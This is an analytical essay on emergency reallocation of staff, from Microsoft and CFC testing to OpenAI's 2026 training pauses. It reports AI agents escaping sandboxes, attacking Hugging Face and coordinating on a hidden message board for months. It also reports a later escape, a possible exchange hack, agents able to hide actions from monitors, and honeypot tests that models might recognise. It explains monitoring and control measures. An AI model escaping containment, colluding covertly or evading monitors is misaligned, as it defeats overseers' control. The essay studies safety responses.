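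This only partly excuses Microsoft. Other cloud companies had been through the same change in technology, and the Board found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also sold an important security log as an extra, which gave it a commercial reason to leave some customers less protected. It seems to have kept the procedure for writing code that came out of the 2002 halt, but not the willingness to put security before sales.

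### Chemical companies share their safety tests

Both Microsoft drives took place inside one company, but in the late 1980s rival chemical companies did safety work together on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs were standard in refrigerators and spray cans, but they damage the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet rays. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Every CFC maker then needed substitutes, and had to find out whether these were poisonous before selling them widely.

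Toxicologists at four of the companies, including DuPont and ICI, summarized what was known about two promising substitutes and sent the summaries to the other large producers. In November 1987, two months after governments signed the Protocol, the producers met in New York and set up the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing. All 17 major producers worldwide eventually sponsored it, according to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety*, a summary of its results. The program began with the two substitutes and later added others.

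Companies organised the work by chemical. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that eight of them shared the tests on one substitute, HCFC-141b. The tests would cost $2–3 million, or less than $400,000 each if the companies split it equally, and they hoped to have results in five years instead of six or seven. Each company kept its manufacturing method to itself and raced to develop it before the tests were complete. DuPont admitted that this was a gamble, because much of the work would be wasted if the chemical turned out to cause cancer. Pfizer took a similar risk with its COVID-19 vaccine, though with far more money and over a much shorter time.

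The whole programme was nearly complete by late 1995. Duminil (1997), in *Biological testing of new fluorinated refrigerants*, reported that the tests took seven years and found the results reassuring. Pooling evidently saved time on some chemicals, but it could not shorten a slow animal study to a few months.

The Protocol gave all 17 companies a reason to cooperate, because a company that refused to join could no longer sell as many CFCs as it liked. No company gained much by testing a substitute alone, since a bad result would rule it out for everyone. If the result was good, the companies would still have plenty to compete over. The four companies' early exchange suggests that some were willing to cooperate even without the Protocol.

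AI companies could pool some of their tests in the same way, such as tests of whether a model hides its real reasons, and still compete on products. They have less reason to do so, because no government has told them to stop selling their existing models. The chemical tests also covered only the risks that the companies had chosen to examine. A chemical can be harmless to breathe and still harm the atmosphere, so the producers had set up a separate joint programme to study environmental effects. HCFC-141b damages the ozone layer less than CFCs do, but it still damages it, and governments later decided to phase out such chemicals too.

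### Code red at Google and OpenAI

AI companies have quickly redirected large numbers of people before, though to compete with each other rather than to make their models safer. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red", fearing that people would ask a chatbot instead of using its search engine. Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had changed the work of numerous groups, and that the company had reassigned teams in research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products until a conference in May 2023.

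Trust and Safety deals with harmful content and misuse, so Google was moving some of its safety staff to product work, the reverse of what an emergency shift to safety would need. Google also relaxed some standards. It gave priority to accuracy and safety for a planned search chatbot, but for other products it would try to reduce hateful or false output rather than prevent it, according to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. The same internal presentation listed more than 20 new products for 2023.

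Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It could move quickly because it had already built a similar system, LaMDA, but had held back from releasing it widely. Pichai later said that even without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later. Google released its first Gemini model, which was meant to match OpenAI's best, in December 2023, a year after its alarm over ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). The model's inaccurate images and text then caused a public outcry.

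Three years later, Google's Gemini 3 was doing well, and on 1 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI ranks urgency from yellow through orange to red, and it had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT. Under the code red, it delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*. Altman also set up daily calls and encouraged temporary transfers between teams. Unlike OpenAI's pauses of 2026, the order was not meant to stop training.

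OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the memo, but the code red deserves little credit for this. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that OpenAI had worked on the model for many months and that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, so it must have existed before the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources helped with the release but were not the reason for it. A better image generator followed within a week, and OpenAI almost certainly began work on that before the memo too.

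OpenAI soon returned to the projects it had delayed. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, ten weeks after the memo. Windows Central's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI declared code red multiple times* reported that Altman described code reds as lasting six or eight weeks and expected to declare one or two a year. A burst that short may suit a product that needs a few weeks of extra attention, but it would suit newcomers to alignment research less well.

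### What made these drives easier or harder

Results came fastest when someone could write down what to do. Windows programmers had a list of known mistakes to look for, toxicologists had standard tests, and Google and OpenAI had systems that were already close to release. The 46 teams looking for the origin of the stolen key had only a list of guesses. In an AI emergency, security staff could immediately start changing passwords, restricting access to a model's weights and checking logs, but alignment researchers might not have a similar list of tasks.

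Someone also has to have the power to stop other work. Gates, Pichai and Altman all had it, and used it within weeks of the briefing in Gates's case and of the events that alarmed them in the other two. They named the work that would wait, which is more useful than announcing a new priority and leaving every manager to find time for it. But Pichai and Altman were asking for work that their companies already rewarded, since a successful product brings revenue and promotions. A chief executive who moved engineers to safety would be asking them to give those up for a while. A safety drive would therefore probably be no faster than a code red, and Microsoft's halt in 2002 is a fairer comparison.

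Success was harder to measure. Altman wanted ChatGPT at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking based on which of two answers users prefer, and wanted to make more use of signals from users. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, warned that training a model to please its users could make it flatter them, which can harm people with delusions. The ranking gave engineers a clear target, but a model could reach it by becoming less honest. Counting security bulletins has a different weakness, since the count can rise when a company is doing its security work well.

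The chemical companies' tests come closest to what a safety drive needs. Toxicologists chose the tests before anyone knew the results, rival companies paid for them together, and a bad enough result could have ended a product the companies had already spent money on. An AI company could give its own tests the same power by deciding before a drive begins which results would keep a model from returning to normal use.

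## What happened when OpenAI paused training in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its training because its agents had broken into another company's systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused AI development over safety. The code red of December 2025 had moved staff to ChatGPT without stopping training, so the pauses of 2026 more closely resemble an emergency in which a company might redirect its research.

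OpenAI stopped and restarted different kinds of work at different times. Some stops followed the break-in, and others followed a discovery about Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release.

| Work affected | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which strong models could execute code or reach the internet | about 20 July | one workload at a time |
| RL training of the latest models planned for release | late July | after two weeks |
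| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | 7 August | one workload at a time |
| Largest planned RL run | on hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| RL training and internal use of the most capable models | between 20 and 25 September | 1 October |

### From the shutdown to the restart

The July incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The tests ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from the internet and other systems. Thousands of agents escaped, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. That day it shut down the service in which its training runs execute code, and later restored it with many more restrictions.

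OpenAI reacted within hours of noticing the evidence, but the evidence had existed for months. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that closely monitoring agents' logs is elementary.

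OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, its engineers strengthened the research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended the monitoring of models. Product work and other research continued. Sam Altman had publicly mentioned a training pause by 30 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but the company did not explain its scope until 18 August.

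Meanwhile OpenAI had found a problem with Astra, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

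The framework probably helped OpenAI decide so quickly. Forlini reports that it had committed the company to pausing development at this threshold, so nobody had to first argue about whether a pause was justified. This is what the commenter on the 2021 crunch-time post had asked for. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company did not stop all work on Astra and was also rewriting the framework. If a company can change a rule during an emergency, even for good reasons, the rule is a weaker commitment than it looks beforehand.

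OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the two-week pause and the new safeguards. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold while researchers did smaller training runs to see how the models behaved. Anthropic had just argued that its own models needed no pause if its safeguards held, though Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had paused some training too.

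The largest run restarted on 28 August, 39 days after the shutdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had held it back until new safety and security requirements for its training environment were in place. OpenAI had written the requirements itself, and no regulator had to agree that it had met them. OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. By then it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical threshold, and it began releasing the model in early September, as Fortune (2026) reported.

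### Where the engineers and chips went

Most of the redirected work that OpenAI described was security engineering. Engineers put stronger sandboxes around any program a model had written, and separated risky workloads from the internet so that escaping would take more than one breach. They also removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, and reduced the number of accounts and programs with permanent access to sensitive systems. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research but published no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost $4–15 million by itself. That estimate excludes engineers' pay and the value of the delayed training.

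The other large job was monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring the agent work it considered riskiest, and had left out some runs in which models used tools. The new system covers all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to every other use of Astra with tools.

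The system first runs simple detectors on the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. If they flag something suspicious, AI investigators that use more compute examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could go on for up to an hour after the detectors first flagged a problem. That is a long time for a program that can run hundreds of commands, but far shorter than the months for which the earlier agents had cooperated unnoticed.

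OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it. If agents use 100 GPU-hours in a monitored test, the monitors use about 20 more. The effect on OpenAI's total compute depends on how much of that total is monitored inference. If the share were half, monitoring would add 10% to the total, and if it were a tenth, monitoring would add 2%. OpenAI did not disclose the share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The 20% figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, which was the share of research and development compute that went to all safety work.

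A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass this research cost on to customers. When the company released Astra, it added similar monitoring wherever customers used the model with tools, again at what OpenAI called a significant compute cost. The company will pay these running costs for as long as the monitors stay on. The spending improves the chance of catching a model that misbehaves, but it doesn't fund research into why the model misbehaved or how to train the next one differently.

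Alignment researchers may even have lost time at first. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the secured systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads first, which implies that some safety research had also been waiting. Alignment researchers need to run Astra to study how it behaves, so a security rule that stops capabilities experiments on it will also stop alignment experiments unless the company has secure systems ready for them.

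OpenAI did change some of its alignment work, and began to apply its main techniques at more stages of the RL runs for its most capable models. For example, it improved the reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, to better detect unsafe actions. It also extended the training that discourages models from lying about what they did or exploiting badly designed tasks. Much of this work seems to consist of using known methods more widely, which engineers can do in weeks. Finding out whether a model behaves well only because it expects a test is a research problem, and it may not be answered by the end of a pause.

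Altman told Alex Heath of TIME that the slowdown had moved significant numbers of researchers and a significant amount of compute to alignment research and monitoring, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. The summary of Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also mentions a shift of resources towards safety. Neither gives a headcount, nor do OpenAI's announcements of August and September, so "significant" could mean 20 people or 500. It is also unclear how many researchers went to monitoring rather than alignment research, which teams they came from, and whether they stayed after training resumed. Several senior alignment staff had left OpenAI around this time, so even a large transfer might not have increased its number of experienced alignment researchers.

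### Where Astra's chips went

OpenAI published better data on compute than on people. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how many GPUs the company assigned to different groups of models for RL work. In the week after the Astra restrictions of 7 August, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

The published percentages are enough to calculate the change in total compute. Suppose Astra-class models had 100 units of compute before the restrictions. They lost 59.2 units and kept 40.8. The other models gained about 85% of the lost compute, or 0.85 × 59.2 = 50.3 units. Since this was a 17.2% increase, they started with 50.3 / 0.172, or about 293 units.

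| Units of RL compute | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +50 |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −9 |

OpenAI took away more than half of Astra's chips but moved nearly all of them to RL work on other models, so the total fell by only about 2%.

The data don't show that 50 units went straight into capabilities research. They cover only one week of the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, and they don't include the purpose of each run. Some of the extra runs may have tested safeguards or trained other models to behave better. But OpenAI mentions researchers finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for restricted work, which sounds more like many separate decisions than a plan to expand alignment research.

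Not all of Astra's original 100 units were going to capabilities research either. From 20 July to 6 August, most Astra-class RL compute went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. If this was still true just before the restrictions, more than 50 of the 100 units were going to these tests. A fall of 59 units would have left only 41, so the tests would have lost at least 9 units even if all other Astra work had stopped. The tests may have finished by then, but the restrictions may have cut some safety work too.

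The shutdown on 20 July had a different effect because it closed a service that many kinds of RL training relied on. RL compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work under the new restrictions. Outsiders who want to slow a company down should therefore prefer a rule about shared infrastructure, which affects nearly everyone, or a limit on total compute. If a rule covers only one model, researchers can use its chips for another.

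Neither kind of pause reserves the freed chips for alignment research. They go to whoever has an experiment ready, since managers don't like to leave expensive chips idle. In August, researchers could probably start ordinary experiments on older models at once, but alignment experiments on Astra had to wait for secured systems. Engineers' time isn't reserved for alignment research either, so an engineer whose run has stopped can spend the next two weeks preparing a better one.

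OpenAI said in its policy newsletter that it was slowing some of its most advanced training to speed up work on safeguards. Using compute to speed up that work requires someone to reserve it for that purpose. Half of the compute Astra lost would have given alignment research about 30 units, or 7.5% of the RL total. Whether that would have helped depends on whether the alignment researchers had useful experiments waiting, which the compute data don't show.

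The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the figures as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves in a company that wanted it to work. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the August restrictions were meant to keep a dangerous model inside secure systems, and their only failure was that they didn't slow the company down. Nobody had said that they would reduce RL training as a whole.

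### Did Astra behave better?

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol in a test based on the July incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity evaluation that the escaped agents had been working on, and set them in a simulated environment with honeypots, which are deliberately tempting targets. The test measured whether a model would attack the security systems around it instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

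In another test, an automated reviewer blocked an action by the model. The model could then stop, look for a safer way, or exploit a weakness to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cyberattack result concerns protection against misuse by people, and a model that does well on it could still take unauthorised actions of its own.

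OpenAI had a relevant new test and its first results within six weeks of the shutdown, which is fast for alignment work. It could move that quickly because the July incident had shown exactly what to look for. The improvement in the model is harder to credit to the pause. OpenAI calls it the culmination of several long-running projects, ranging from changes early in training to more careful grading during RL. Most of that work must have started before the emergency, as with GPT-5.2 and the code red.

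The result of zero also leaves room for a low true rate. If a model shows a behaviour in none of *n* independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 100 tests, that would be 3%. If a company ran 5,000 agents in the same situation, a 3% rate would mean 150 agents attacking their surroundings. That number of agents is plausible, since thousands took part in the July escape.

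A larger difficulty is that Astra may have avoided the honeypots only because it recognised them. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation of its tests in Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model. The system card also reports that misbehaviour is harder to detect in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol by examining what the model does and how it reasons. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring just as it was releasing a model on which monitoring works less well. The tests are good evidence that Astra was less likely to repeat the July behaviour in similar conditions, but weaker evidence about how it would act in an unfamiliar situation.

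### The September escape

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, another agent escaped containment. It was a research model being tested on how well it could search for information. It was not supposed to have internet access, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and announced a second pause. Kahn concluded that the earlier repairs had been insufficient.

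The escape shows that the new network controls still had a gap after at least a month of work. It doesn't contradict Astra's test results, because reports describe the escaped model only as an internal research model.

The second pause covered more than the two-week pause in July and August. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI systems that improve themselves, wrote that all inference for the most capable models remained stopped, so researchers could neither train these models nor use them in their own work. OpenAI said that before restarting, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more attacks on its own systems. It would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again as AI developed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

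OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of these models on 1 October, this time with no internet access during the training of its strongest models (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The pause had lasted at least 6 days, counting from the announcement, and at most 11, counting from the escape. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could not object that the conditions were too weak.

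OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and engineers fixed them. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the work also helped to protect companies unconnected with OpenAI's models. A company can hand this kind of work to agents quickly because a successful escape is easy to recognise and thousands of failed attempts take little human time.

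During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to operate, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on the strongest models. It called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. Training resumed three days later, so the October restart very probably lacked a full safety case.

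### A fast stop and a narrow repair

OpenAI's supporters can point to how quickly it acted. It closed a central service on the day it found the problem. Within about a month it had written new rules for isolating models and extended its monitoring, and it held back its largest run until the new requirements were in place. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that a company should slow down for as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. The 28 August restart fits that approach better than the two-week pause does.

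Critics can reply that an agent escaped 23 days after OpenAI met its own standard. The August measures covered isolation, monitoring and training, but the engineers had missed a weakness, and one can be enough for an agent to escape. The worry about patches in the crunch-time discussion therefore applies to security as well as to alignment. After an incident, it is natural to close the route that the last agent used, but the next agent can look for a different one.

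OpenAI deserves some credit because the September incident was smaller than the one in July. A single agent sent queries to a chatbot, whereas in July hundreds had attacked a company. The new controls may have limited the damage, though the agent may simply have had a more harmless task. Transluce, an independent AI research group, also found evidence of a possible second incident, in which an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented when Kahn wrote about it. If Transluce is right, the September failure was considerably worse than OpenAI's account of it.

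OpenAI also has a poor record of noticing such things. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found in a broad review begun after the July attack. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Until someone does, a month without a reported escape is only modest evidence that there was none.

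The speed of the security work is therefore well established, but its quality is in doubt. For alignment research, even the amount of extra work is unknown, though the pauses were probably too short to add much. Security engineers could make good use of two weeks because they were repairing systems that they or their colleagues had built. A capabilities engineer who joined an alignment team when RL training stopped in late July would have had two weeks to learn the subject before they could return to their old job, and even less time in September.

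## How much could reassigned people and AI agents add to alignment research?

An emergency longer than OpenAI's pauses would give reassigned staff time to learn alignment research, while AI agents could start at once. How much either would contribute depends on the work, which ranges from tasks a capabilities engineer could start immediately to questions that specialists have not yet clearly defined.

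### Which skills transfer

Evaluations, which test how a model behaves, are probably the easiest place to start. For example, a newcomer could write 50 programming tasks that a model can pass either by repairing a faulty program or by changing the tests, and count how often it changes the tests. Engineers who already close such loopholes in reinforcement learning tasks would only have to measure how often the model uses them.

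Training methods transfer almost as well. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document or web page for an agent to follow. A newcomer could train a model to ignore such instructions, then check that it still follows its user's. Infrastructure work requires even less knowledge of alignment. An engineer who has spent years speeding up training runs could cut the time a monitor needs to flag a suspicious action.

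Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to take up. A typical task is to build a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is about to say something it has reason to think false. Capabilities researchers know how models work and could have a probe running within days. But the probe might have learned to detect something else that accompanied the lies in its training examples, such as a fictional setting. Specialists know many of these problems and design experiments to rule them out, while a newcomer could spend a month on a result that a specialist would quickly reject.

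Newcomers would find it hardest to contribute to questions where researchers disagree about what would count as an answer. For example, a model may know better than its overseers whether a plan is dangerous. The overseers want to train it to report what it knows, but the training may instead teach it to report whatever they would believe. Paul Christiano and others described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. One task is to look for a case where a proposed training method would give a perfect score to a model that misleads its overseers. Programming skill helps little with this, and a company has no quick way to find out which of its engineers would be good at it.

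The easiest work to start isn't necessarily the most important. If a company let newcomers choose whatever they could start soonest, it might end up with hundreds of evaluations and hardly anyone asking what a good score proves. It would do better to have newcomers take over the evaluations and infrastructure that specialists now maintain. The specialists could then spend more time on the harder questions, though they would also have to teach the newcomers.

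### Why extra people can slow the work down

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Programmers now call this Brooks's law. Part of the reason is that the number of pairs of people who could talk to each other grows much faster than the team. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of 10 has 45, a team of 100 has 4,950, and a team of 400 has 79,800.

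A company can avoid most of these links by dividing people into small teams. If 400 people worked in 50 teams of eight, each team would have 28 internal links, or 1,400 across all teams. Another 1,225 would connect the 50 team leaders. The total, 2,625, is about 3% of the original number, but this structure works only if the teams rarely need anything from each other. If one team changed how it measured deception, for example, every team that used the measure would need to know.

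Some work must also happen in sequence. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months and cannot be divided among several women. In alignment research, someone may have to train a model, find out how it misbehaves, design a remedy, retrain the model and test it again. Suppose a project has 10 weeks of such steps and 40 weeks of work that people can share. One person would finish in 50 weeks, 10 people in 14 weeks and 100 people in 10.4 weeks, even if communication took no time. The last 90 people would save less than four weeks. They would probably be more useful on other projects, but those projects would need supervisors too.

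Supervisors may be the tightest limit. In an example with invented numbers, a company has 100 experienced alignment researchers, each of whom can train three newcomers in half a year. The company has 400 experienced researchers after six months and, if each of them trains three more people, 1,600 after a year. An experienced researcher normally produces one unit of research per half-year, but teaching three people takes up half their time. A newcomer produces a tenth of a unit while learning.

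| Half-year | Experienced researchers | Newcomers | Research produced | Research without any training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,200 | 320 | 100 |
| 3 (training ends) | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 100 |

In the first half-year, the experienced researchers produce 50 units of research and the newcomers produce 30, a fifth less in total than if the company had trained nobody. The company makes up the loss about two and a half weeks into the second half-year, and by the end of the year it has produced twice as much as it would have without the training. Training on this scale would therefore be a very good idea if the emergency lasted two years but a mistake if it lasted three months, and a company may not know at the start how long it will last.

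The example assumes that people with six months' experience can train others, which may be optimistic. If only the original 100 could teach, the company would have 700 experienced researchers after a year instead of 1,600. But it would produce 380 units in the second half-year instead of 320, because the first 300 graduates would be doing research rather than teaching. Even if everyone can teach, a company that needs results within the year shouldn't necessarily grow as fast as it can.

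The example also leaves out the pivot penalty and assumes there are enough good projects for 1,600 people. But three newcomers per specialist is realistic, since moving a tenth of the four largest companies' staff to safety would give about the same ratio.

### What agents do in everyday research

AI agents need little of this teaching, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day worked by someone in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how long agents run, including agents that run at the same time and those started by other agents. An agent that spends three hours on a bad idea adds three hours to the total, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's researchers get four times as much done.

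OpenAI found that when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of cases. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct it.

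The agents are improving quickly. In October they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave them, so the agents' ability may have grown by more or less than these figures suggest. Success varied by task, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. The success rate for watching training runs is encouraging for safety monitoring, though noticing that a run has gone wrong is presumably easier than noticing that a model is hiding something.

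Agents could also take over some of the teaching. OpenAI's staff report that agents are particularly good at solving problems with the company's own research systems. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with these problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. In the example of the 100 experienced researchers, suppose agents answered enough practical questions to cut teaching from half of a specialist's time to a quarter. The company would produce 105 units in the first half-year instead of 80, and training newcomers would increase total output from the start. Agents would be less help in teaching newcomers to judge whether a result means anything.

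A better model can make a large difference to the person using it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. Another limitation is that the task had an obvious score.

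Much research has no such score, and faster programming may speed it up less. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it instantaneous, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects. One commenter in a discussion of a post on this subject by Thomas Kwa of METR described a similar limit in product development. Their team could test more ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

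Such limits haven't stopped capabilities research at Anthropic from accelerating. METR estimates that AI has helped to double the pace there, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the estimate is right, AI could probably speed up alignment research about as much where researchers can measure progress as well as they can in capabilities research, and less elsewhere.

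### How agents handle open-ended questions

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent something rather than carry out instructions (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new method for the later stages of training, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that method, and neither model had seen it.

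GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. The agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still didn't match it, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments.

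Agents did no better when they had to write a whole research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

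A good supervisor might have prevented the agents' mistakes. The agents understood the questions and suggested approaches close to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, but the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

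Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. An hour with an experienced researcher might have helped more than another $1,500 of computing, because the researcher could have told the agent to drop an approach and start again.

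Other tests had similar results. When Prime Intellect gave several models an optimisation task, none found a fundamentally new method, though some chose and ran their experiments much better than others. METR (2026) judged the later Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

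A lack of new methods would matter less in some emergencies than in others. During its first pause, OpenAI mostly applied known alignment techniques more widely, and AI agents could do much of that work. Agents would be a weaker substitute for specialists if the company didn't know what to try.

### Agents as alignment researchers

Agents have done much better on alignment problems where results can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The weak model represents those people.

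The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. For example, suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80% correctly if trained on the correct answers. The gap is 20 percentage points, so a method that recovers half of it would bring the strong model to 70%.

Anthropic reports that two of its researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Agents running Claude then recovered 97% in five more days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. On the invented scores above, the people would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The comparison is uneven because two people can't put in 800 hours in a week, but agents are useful in an emergency largely because they can. The models they experimented on were small, and the method might not work as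 well on the strongest ones.

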